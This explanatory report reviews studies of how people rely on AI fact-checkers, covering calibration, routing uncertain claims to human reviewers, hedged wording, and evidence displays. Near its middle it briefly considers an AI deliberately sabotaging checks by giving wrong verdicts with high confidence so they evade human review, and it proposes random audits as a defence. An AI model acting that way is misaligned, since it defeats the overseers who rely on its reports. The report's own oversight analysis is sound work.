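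Claims that an AI is politically biased can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversation changed people's minds less if the researchers had told them that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

This kind of distrust doesn't help people tell Grok's right verdicts from its wrong ones, because a reader's party is unrelated to whether Grok is right about a particular claim. Hiding the AI's name might remove the partisan split, but users may reasonably want to know whose system they're using, and someone who tags Grok already knows. Letting people choose an assistant they like would probably make them more willing to accept its verdicts. But since Grok and Perplexity sometimes give opposite verdicts, it could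 also leave the two parties with opposite beliefs about the same post.

### Why wrong verdicts persuade people

Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment often said they accepted GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts because the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the model. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the errors did not seem to make them look more closely. Their confidence was also a weak warning sign, since across the groups that had help it averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when people were wrong.

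Of the participants who saw only the explanation and resisted a wrong verdict, 40.7% had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5's explanation labeled the claim false, but then gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as his place of death and the Bronx as the location of his grave. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

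When people also had the passages, 63.5% of those who resisted a wrong verdict relied on the passages and only 15.9% on a contradiction. Without the passages, people who knew little about a topic could catch an error only if the explanation contained a visible fault. Advising people to read the explanation more carefully would therefore do little to help them spot one that is wrong but consistent, because they need something other than the AI's own argument to check it against.

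### Letting the AI replace the search for evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. It can occur even when the AI's explanation is unpersuasive, because a person may accept the verdict after barely reading the explanation. In trial data, it shows up as checks that people could have made but didn't.

Yazan and colleagues measured these checks directly, with a browser extension that recorded which sites people visited. Each question's page showed the chatbot's answer and a web search button, and people could also use any other source. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Someone whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher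 had more than 90% lower odds of visiting a website for a given question.

Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites was not. This doesn't show that web search is useless for checking an AI, because the researchers chose questions on which search results often mislead and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common mistakes in those results. People who searched could easily find the same mistake. Participants also decided for themselves when to check, so the comparison isn't causal.

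If checking is mostly a personal habit, a general reminder to verify the AI's answers may have little effect, because people who never check may ignore it and people who always check don't need it. A prompt that appears only when the AI is more likely to be wrong has a better chance of helping people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### The chatbot's manner

A friendly manner can also increase reliance. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people to a neutral or a warm version of the GPT-4.1 chatbot. The warm version gave the same information but praised the question, used emojis and emotional words, and offered to discuss the topic further.

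The table shows how warmth and three other factors changed the odds that people agreed with the chatbot. For all rows except warmth, it gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation:

| Factor | Change in odds when the chatbot was right | Change in odds when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of neutral style | × 1.9 (not significant) | × 2.1 |
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
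| Familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that a chatbot's warmth made people agree more with its wrong answers. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), so warmth seems to have made people agree with the chatbot more in general. A neutral style should reduce over-reliance, but it may also make people reject more correct answers.

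Higher trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In this experiment, where half the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was right. Familiarity with the topic did not protect people from wrong answers. People familiar with a topic may have felt that they knew it without knowing the detail in question.

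People gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so their experience in the experiment may have influenced the ratings. For instance, someone who had just found a different answer online might have rated the question as hard for the chatbot.

Knowing more about AI was the most promising trait for telling when the chatbot was right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people one standard deviation higher in chatbot literacy had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly, and they did not do significantly worse when it was right. Training people about chatbots might therefore help, but the experiment didn't train anyone, and participants who knew more about chatbots may also have differed in other ways.

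### Whether checking is worth the effort

People sometimes skip checking an AI's answer because the check takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), based on experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money they could earn.

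In Si and colleagues' study, reading the passages as well as the explanation took about 1.7 minutes longer per claim and raised calculated accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, so each extra correct judgement took about 100 minutes of reading. If the AI had been right on 98% of the claims and people had responded to it in the same way, each extra correct judgement would have taken about 18 hours. A reader curious about the Bee Gees might reasonably skip the passages, but a newspaper should read them before accusing someone of fraud.

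The people in Yazan and colleagues' study had little financial reason to check. They earned £12.50 an hour, and the accuracy bonus of 10 pence per question was worth about 29 seconds' pay. Yet 82 of them visited websites for every question, so money can't have been their only motive.

Researchers can test whether effort is the cause by varying the reward for a correct answer or the time a check takes. If people check more when checks are quicker or the reward is larger, the remedy is to make the evidence quicker to read, or to pay for checking where errors matter most. More checking improves discrimination only if it tends to reveal which verdicts are wrong, and it takes time even when the AI is right.

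### Requiring a first answer or a pause

Cognitive forcing functions are designs meant to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's and one that made them wait for the advice. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

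But requiring a first answer doesn't reliably improve discrimination. In Spillner and colleagues' study, it made participants more likely to accept wrong advice, and in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, it lowered the reliance loss but not the discrimination loss.

A short pause after the advice may work better, at least for people who trust the AI a lot. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every science question. When their rating was above 8, the software showed the AI's next answer, asked them to consider it carefully and made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. It also lowered the sum of under-reliance and over-reliance, so people had not just become more suspicious of all the AI's answers.

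When trust was below 5, the researchers tried a different delay. For ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared, users saw a message saying that the AI was thinking. This did not help. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and users who found out might trust the tool even less. Extra time seems useful only when people have something to think about. Across all five groups in Si and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.10.

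A ten-second pause takes little time for one claim, but pausing on every claim would add about 16% to the minute that people spent on each claim with an explanation. Users may also learn to let the pause pass without thinking about the claim.

### Adapting the help to a person's trust

An assistant can change its help as a person's trust changes. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. The assistant added an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

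With simulated assistants, the supporting arguments reduced under-reliance at moments of low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. The counter-arguments reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust by 10% to 23%. Showing the same arguments all the time worked less well. Constant supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate, and constant counter-arguments made people with high trust less accurate when the AI was overconfident. The researchers suspect that people who always saw supporting arguments came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

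The researchers then repeated the science test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table covers questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance, low and high trust combined | 83.5% | 68.2% |
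| Final accuracy, low and high trust combined | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People became better at choosing when to switch. The gap between how often they switched to correct advice and how often they switched to wrong advice (100% minus the third row) rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points.

The way the assistant produced its counter-arguments may explain part of this gain. Llama answered each question ten times, and the assistant gave the majority answer. It could show a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached the other answer. A counter-argument was therefore a sign that the attempts had disagreed, which helps people judge whether the model might be wrong. An assistant that argued against every answer equally well would not provide this clue.

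In the tests with simulated assistants, people who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the delay may have contributed to the results. The comparisons also cover only moments of low or high trust, and the help people had already received could affect who reached those moments. Larger trials should compare everyone in each group over the whole session.

An ordinary fact-checking tool would also have no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of people's interactions with the AI. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings people gave, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. A tool could occasionally ask for a rating, but frequent questions would annoy people. The researchers also recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling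 their trust, because someone could use the same information to manipulate them.

High trust is fine if the AI is accurate enough to justify it. Suppose a counter-argument raises people's accuracy on the AI's errors (W) by 14 points but also makes them reject some correct verdicts. If the AI is right 71% of the time, overall accuracy improves as long as people's accuracy on its correct verdicts (R) falls by less than 5.7 points. If the AI is right 98% of the time, R must fall by less than about 0.3 points. Warnings for users with high trust therefore need to be much more selective when the AI is very accurate, unless missing an error would be especially harmful.

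### Learning when the AI fails

People can't learn which verdicts to doubt if they never find out which ones were wrong. Berger and colleagues argue that experiments underestimate what people and AI can achieve together because few provide this feedback. They reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice.

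The table gives Hedges' g for people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The difference between experiments that gave feedback and those that didn't is clearest in experiments with explanations. Berger and colleagues found no clear difference among experiments without explanations. They suggest that explanations are more useful when people can find out which ones to believe.

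This is promising but weak evidence that feedback improves discrimination. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and both positive estimates are compatible with zero. Feedback could also eliminate the loss by teaching people to follow whichever is better overall, themselves or the AI, without helping them spot individual errors. A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning feedback and comparing how often people accept the AI's correct and wrong verdicts before and after training.

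In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, feedback alone wasn't enough to stop participants' reliance on the AI from varying with their trust in it, even though they learned the correct answer after every question. The simulated AI's errors were random at each level of confidence, so only its confidence score could help participants predict them. An AI fact-checker's errors may be easier to anticipate if they cluster in particular topics or types of claim.

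In everyday fact-checking, the correct answer may arrive weeks later or not at all, so an organisation could instead train people on old claims with reliable verdicts, showing the AI's answer first and the correct one afterwards. People would learn little about a very accurate AI's errors from ordinary claims. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a session of 30 claims has about a 55% chance of containing no errors. As in a trial, the session should therefore include extra claims that the AI actually got wrong. The trainers should also tell people how rare such errors are in normal use, so that they don't distrust the AI too much.

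## Using the AI's confidence to divide the work and to inform the user

Many AI systems can give a confidence figure with each verdict. An organisation can use this figure to route claims, so that the AI settles high-confidence claims alone and people judge the rest. Or the organisation can show the figure to users and let them decide which verdicts to check. Both uses require that verdicts with higher confidence be right more often.

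### Checking the confidence figures

To check an AI's confidence calibration, testers run it on claims with reliable reference verdicts, group its verdicts by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here are invented results for two AIs that each gave 1,000 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct, AI A | Correct, AI B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 65% |
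| 95% | 500 | 95% | 85% |

AI A is well calibrated, while AI B is overconfident by 10, 15 and 10 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts. It is zero for AI A and 11.5 points for AI B.

The check needs many verdicts in each group. With 100 verdicts at 80% confidence, measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so a well-calibrated AI could easily score 75% or 85%.

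An AI can also pass a calibration check without being much use. If GPT-5.4 had given every verdict on the PolitiFact claims 88% confidence, it would have looked perfectly calibrated, even though only 42% of its "true" verdicts were correct. Testers should therefore check "true" and "false" verdicts separately. They should also check that confidence varies, because no one can use a constant figure to decide which claims to look at again.

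Users don't automatically trust an AI the right amount, even when it is well calibrated. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o, but when the AI was fairly sure a claim was true or false, they would have done better by copying its answer.

To use the AI's confidence well, people also need to know how reliable they are. Suppose an AI is 70% confident that a claim is true, and a reader thinks it is false. If she is right on 80% of similar claims and her errors are independent of the AI's, there is a 63% chance that she is right, and she should keep her answer. If she is right on only 60% of similar claims, the chance falls to 39%, and she should follow the AI.

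### Where the figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the AI for one. This takes a single run and works with commercial models whose developers hide the internal probabilities. But the model generates the figure as text, and it may not match the model's reasoning. Schwarz (2026) describes four cases in which expert auditors found that a forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out the right answer and then given a probability inconsistent with its analysis.

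How developers score models can also encourage false certainty. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) points out that many tests reward guessing over abstaining. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. The paper proposes a score based on the probabilities the model gives to all the possible answers, so that probability placed on "I don't know" counts differently from probability placed on a wrong answer.

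Another method is to run the AI many times on the same claim and count how often it reaches the same verdict. If the verdict on the Neptune claim is "true" in 40 of 50 runs, the confidence is 80%. The runs differ because the model's output is partly random, so it may search for different things and find different pages.

Fifty runs cost about 50 times as much as one. They also measure consistency rather than accuracy, since all 50 may agree on the wrong verdict if every search leads to the same mistaken article. Testers need to check agreement figures against reference verdicts, as they would the AI's stated confidence.

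### Sending the low-confidence claims to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority rating as the reference verdict.

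The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It searched the web for evidence on each sentence and gave a verdict with quotations and reasons. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting faults, keeping about 33. They used the most common verdict as the AI's verdict and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. Because there were two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1. It was fairly well calibrated.

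The researchers also had 475 people, recruited through the online service Prolific, rate the sentences without the AI's help. The participants could search the web. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, so the scores measure how often people reached the right verdict, not how often they were misled.

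The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 human ratings, and the majority vote among them was right on 80.6% of sentences, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same wave. The AI was more accurate overall by either figure.

But people did better on the sentences with the lowest AI confidence. The researchers used the people's majority vote for the 280 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or below, and the AI's verdict for the rest. The percentages in the paper give approximately these counts:

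| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct | Verdict used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | People's |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) | AI's |

Together, 1,513 and 200 make 1,713 correct verdicts, or 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone is the share of sentences sent to people, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

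0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

This gain was statistically significant, but it took a lot of work. People completed about 25 ratings an hour, so 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or roughly two hours for each of the 30 or so extra correct verdicts. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would take about 420 hours, though, and their verdicts would be less accurate than the AI's.

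Routing also changes which errors remain. Of the 205 wrong verdicts left, people made about 80, and 125 are high-confidence AI verdicts that nobody checked. W in the earlier formula is zero for those unchecked claims, because nobody could catch the AI's mistake.

### Two conditions for a gain

Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to the AI's confidence being fairly well calibrated and to people's errors differing somewhat from the AI's. In their data, as the AI's confidence fell, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's did.

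If either condition had failed, routing could have lowered accuracy. If the confidence figure had been uninformative, the 280 sentences would have been no harder than average. The AI would have been right on 87.7% of them and people on 80.6%, so using people's verdicts would have lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point. If the figure had been informative but people had found the same sentences even harder than the AI did and scored 55%, routing would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.8 points.

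The confidence figure doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated to be useful for routing. AI B in the first table is right on only 85% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence, but those verdicts are still more reliable than its others. An organisation that has measured this can set its threshold to allow for the overconfidence. Users who see "95%" on the screen can't correct for it unless someone tells them how far off the figure is.

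### Choosing which claims people should judge

The best confidence threshold sends people only the claims on which they are likely to be more accurate than the AI. In Jain and colleagues' data, thresholds of around 0.62 gave the highest accuracy, but some thresholds up to 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.74 sent people extra sentences on which they were, on balance, less accurate than the AI. Overall accuracy stayed above the AI's only because people had done better than the AI on the least certain sentences.

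The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated. They list this as a key limitation. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing a threshold on half of their claims and measuring accuracy on the other half.

With about 33 usable runs per sentence, a confidence of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.08, so another set of runs would put many borderline sentences on the other side of the threshold. This would have little effect on overall accuracy, because people and the AI are about equally accurate near the best threshold. But it could be hard to justify to someone whose statement the AI judged without human review.

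A more flexible approach, called learning to defer, also considers who would judge the claim. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), in which a model learns when to leave a decision to someone else. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated "ask the expert" as one more answer the model could choose, and trained the model on cases where the expert's answer was known. A fact-checking system built this way might send a claim about a court ruling to a legal reporter even when it is 75% confident, but settle a chemistry claim itself at 65% because nobody on the staff knows more about chemistry.

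Such a system needs a record of each person's verdicts on similar claims. Most of these methods also assume that people's accuracy stays the same, so the system can go out of date if it changes. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, and help from the AI can change people's accuracy too. In a later wave of the experiment, people who saw the AI's evidence did better on the low-confidence sentences, which raised the routed total to 91.3%.

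### Whether people should drop out once the AI is better

The AI rater was more accurate than the people overall but less accurate on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so letting it judge everything was not the best choice in this case. An AI's confidence figure can help identify groups of claims that people judge more accurately, even when the AI is better on average.

This reply gets weaker as AI improves, because routing claims to people adds less accuracy. Suppose a newer AI has low confidence on only 3% of claims, and people are 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those. Routing those claims to people would raise overall accuracy by 0.3 points. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone consistently did better than people and AI together, there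 would be little reason to keep people in most decisions.

They still expect people to have a role, for several reasons. AI ability is uneven, so a model that is better overall may do unexpectedly badly on some problems. People and AI may be harder to fool together, because an attack that exploits a weakness in one may not work on the other. Future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the checking process. And people will have to say whether AI systems act in line with human values, which change over time.

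The last reason led to a disagreement in the comments on a post about the work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. A reader argued that AI would become able to predict how people respond in new situations. Bridgers replied that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so an AI's proposals would need their approval. The reader agreed that people are the source, but said that if an AI could accurately predict a committee's decision, the committee wouldn't need to meet.

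Values matter more when fact-checkers decide which claims deserve attention, or whether a literally true claim is misleading, than when they check whether phosphorus feeds algae, because that answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The reader's argument also assumes that the AI's predictions are accurate, and checking that requires some real human decisions to compare them with, so it is a better argument for consulting people less often than for never consulting them. Factual questions also require some human judgments, since the 87.7% figure depends on reference verdicts from trained people.

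Possible sabotage is a reason not to use confidence alone to decide which verdicts people review. An AI that deliberately gave wrong verdicts could give them consistently, so they would have high confidence and not reach human reviewers. People should also check a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts, which would catch some ordinary errors too, like the 125 in the DeepMind study.

### Showing people the AI's confidence

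When people make the final decision on every claim, the AI can show them its confidence and let them decide which claims to check themselves. But most people seem to accept that figure without questioning it.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, the AI was right 70% of the time whatever confidence it displayed. Only 26% of the people working with the overconfident AI realised that its confidence was too high. Among those working with the underconfident AI, which claimed 60% confidence on average, 29% realised that its confidence was too low. Most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right. The underconfident AI helped people just over half as much as the well-calibrated one.

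The researchers then tested another 126 people to see whether a warning would help. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant with an example. Participants practised on ten photographs, learned after each one whether their answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. They then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

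| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, no warning | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

About three quarters of the people working with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but none of the improvements in accuracy was statistically significant. People warned about the overconfident AI overcorrected. They followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. Overall, they adopted its advice less often than others adopted advice from the equally accurate, well-calibrated AI.

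The results for the underconfident AI are more surprising. The message said, in effect, that this AI was right more often than its stated confidence implied, which was a reason to rely on it more. But adoption hardly rose, and people's trust in its predictions fell. They seem to have concluded that because the AI's confidence was wrong, its answers were worse too.

Li and colleagues combined the warning with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. They also ran the two experiments separately, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each one. Their "well-calibrated" AI was calibrated only on average. Its confidence varied by up to 15 points around 70%, and the researchers didn't ensure that verdicts with 80% confidence were right more often than verdicts with 60%. People might benefit more from a confidence figure that reliably distinguished correct verdicts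 from incorrect ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that the fundamental solution is to calibrate the AI's confidence figure. This is often easy to do before users see it. If tests show that an AI is right on 70% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, the software can display 70% instead. Users then don't have to remember a warning and adjust the number themselves.

A single figure for a whole answer can still hide that one part is solid and another is doubtful. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) tested ways of marking the parts separately. They showed 104 employees of a technology company an AI's answer about Beyoncé's films, together with a Wikipedia passage. About half of the answer was wrong. Participants most liked the design that coloured each phrase on a scale from red to green to show how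 well the passage supported it.

Participants found the coloured answer easy to check, and they trusted the AI more than when they saw the same answer without colours. This extra trust may have been reasonable if they trusted the colours to show them the errors, but it would be harmful if they also came to trust the red phrases more. The researchers used only one answer and didn't measure whether people judged claims more accurately, so the study doesn't show whether the extra trust was reasonable or harmful.

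### Putting doubt into words

Chatbots usually convey confidence through their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading the models' explanations.

People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful signal of their reliability that the standard explanations didn't convey.

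In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

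First-person doubt is therefore the better-supported choice, but the evidence that it works better than impersonal doubt is modest, because a significant effect for one phrase and a non-significant effect for the other don't prove that the two differ. Readers may also take "It's not clear" to mean that the evidence is poor and nobody knows the answer, rather than that the assistant is unsure. An assistant should use the phrase that fits the situation, because "I couldn't find a source" and "the sources disagree" require different checks.

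The benefit also depends on where the doubt appears. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 claims. It has high confidence on 80 of them and is right on 77, and it has low confidence on 20 and is right on 13. Its user accepts every verdict given without a hedge and checks every hedged one herself, getting 75% of those right:

| Where the AI expresses doubt | User's correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90 |
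| On the 20 low-confidence claims | 77 + 15 = 92 |
| On all 100 claims | 75 |

If the AI hedges on every claim, the user can't tell which ones need her attention, and she does worse than if it never hedged. An assistant should therefore hedge only when the evidence leaves a claim in doubt, and otherwise state its verdict plainly.

The AI should also say which part of a claim it is unsure about. For the claim about Neptune, it could write: "Neptune has more than 13 known moons. I'm less sure that only one spacecraft has visited, because my source describes Voyager 2's visit but doesn't rule out others." The user then knows what to look up, which she wouldn't learn from a standard notice that AI can make mistakes. A bare "unsure" may mislead her, as it may have misled participants about two false headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' trial.

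One reader may take a word like "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A percentage is more precise, but it helps only if testers have checked it. An assistant can give both the word and the percentage when the exact figure matters, such as when an editor has a rule about how sure the newsroom must be before publishing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the rule "Express uncertainty". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this rule as a guideline, which in the Spec is a default that users and developers can override.

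OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce an August 18, 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification matters for fact-checking because people often build a claim into a question. If someone asks when the second spacecraft reached Neptune, the assistant should say that there is no evidence of a second visit, even if it could confidently supply a date.

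OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, from 2024, went further and ranked possible answers from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but deciding when to hedge also requires knowing how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and an answer has a probability p of being right. Stating it confidently scores 2 × (2p − 1) points on average, and hedging scores 2p − 1. Whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, confidence scores twice as much, so a model that maximised this score would never hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, a confident answer averages 6p − 4 points, which is more than 2p − 1 only when p is above 0.75. Hedging is then the best choice when p is between 0.5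 and 0.75. A developer who wants honest hedging therefore has to penalise confident errors more than they reward confident right answers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It includes calibration in its account of honesty, saying that Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" (quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*). One reason it gives for emphasizing honesty is that people need to be able to trust what AI tells them as it becomes more capable and influential (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). The constitution also rejects help that hedges everything and treats excessive caution as a real drawback.

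Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it against their interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A reader who just wants to know whether a rumour is true might be happy to let the AI check it, while a trainee journalist who wants to learn how to check claims would benefit more from some guidance.

This standard concerns what people want from the AI, and it doesn't guarantee that they trust the right verdicts. Someone might endorse relying on an AI because they wrongly believe it is nearly always correct. To have good reasons for endorsing their reliance, they need to know how often the AI is right on claims like theirs, so the rule on reliance depends on the rule on calibration.

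OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a target and doesn't claim that the models already meet it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Anyone choosing an AI fact-checker therefore has to test its wording. They can show people a sample of its answers, ask them how likely each verdict is to be right, and compare their estimates with the AI's accuracy in the same kind of table used to test the AI's own confidence.

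## Choosing what the assistant shows

Besides a confidence figure, a fact-checking assistant can show its verdict, an explanation, quoted evidence, a list of search results, or arguments for both sides. This choice affects how often people judge correctly when the AI is right (R) and when it is wrong (W).

Jain and colleagues give an example of a full display for a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries. The assistant splits the sentence into two claims and rates both accurate, with 95% confidence. Its reasoning is that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. Three quotations with links appear below the reasoning, followed by the searches that found them.

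One quotation gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams for fresh strawberries. The reasoning leaves this range out, so people who see only the verdict and the reasoning won't learn that 100 grams of some strawberries provides just an eighth of the daily amount. Showing only the quotations gives people both figures, but they have to decide for themselves what the figures mean.

### Ten groups and the AI's least certain verdicts

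In the second wave of the DeepMind study, ten separate groups of about 72 people each judged sentences on which the AI was unsure. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences that the routing rule sends to people, and the AI was right on 60.5% of them. Everyone could search the web. One group had no help from the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, along with warnings that it could be misleading.

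| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower | No significant change |
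| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher | Significantly lower | No significant change |
| Arguments for both sides | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

A caption in the paper lists the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix lists it as 67.3%. Only the appendix figure is consistent with the group's separate accuracy scores for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The accuracy gain from quoted evidence is therefore 6 points rather than 4.

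The three groups missing from the table saw either the verdict alone or no verdict. They did better than the unaided group when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant.

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. People who saw it did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but lowered it by about 19 points when the AI was wrong. On these difficult sentences, the loss more than cancelled the benefit.

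The list of search results alone hardly helped, although people spent the longest on it. The assistant apparently helped by picking out a few relevant passages. Every kind of help slowed people down, and quoted evidence took longer than several other kinds.

Showing a confidence score did not protect people from the AI's errors. The AI's confidence was 62% or less for all 280 sentences, and the display labelled even 65% as "low". People who saw this label beside a wrong verdict still did worse than people with no help.

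The researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and the overall gain from quoted evidence (p = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine tests. The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong is also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors of similar comparisons in the study, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 10.

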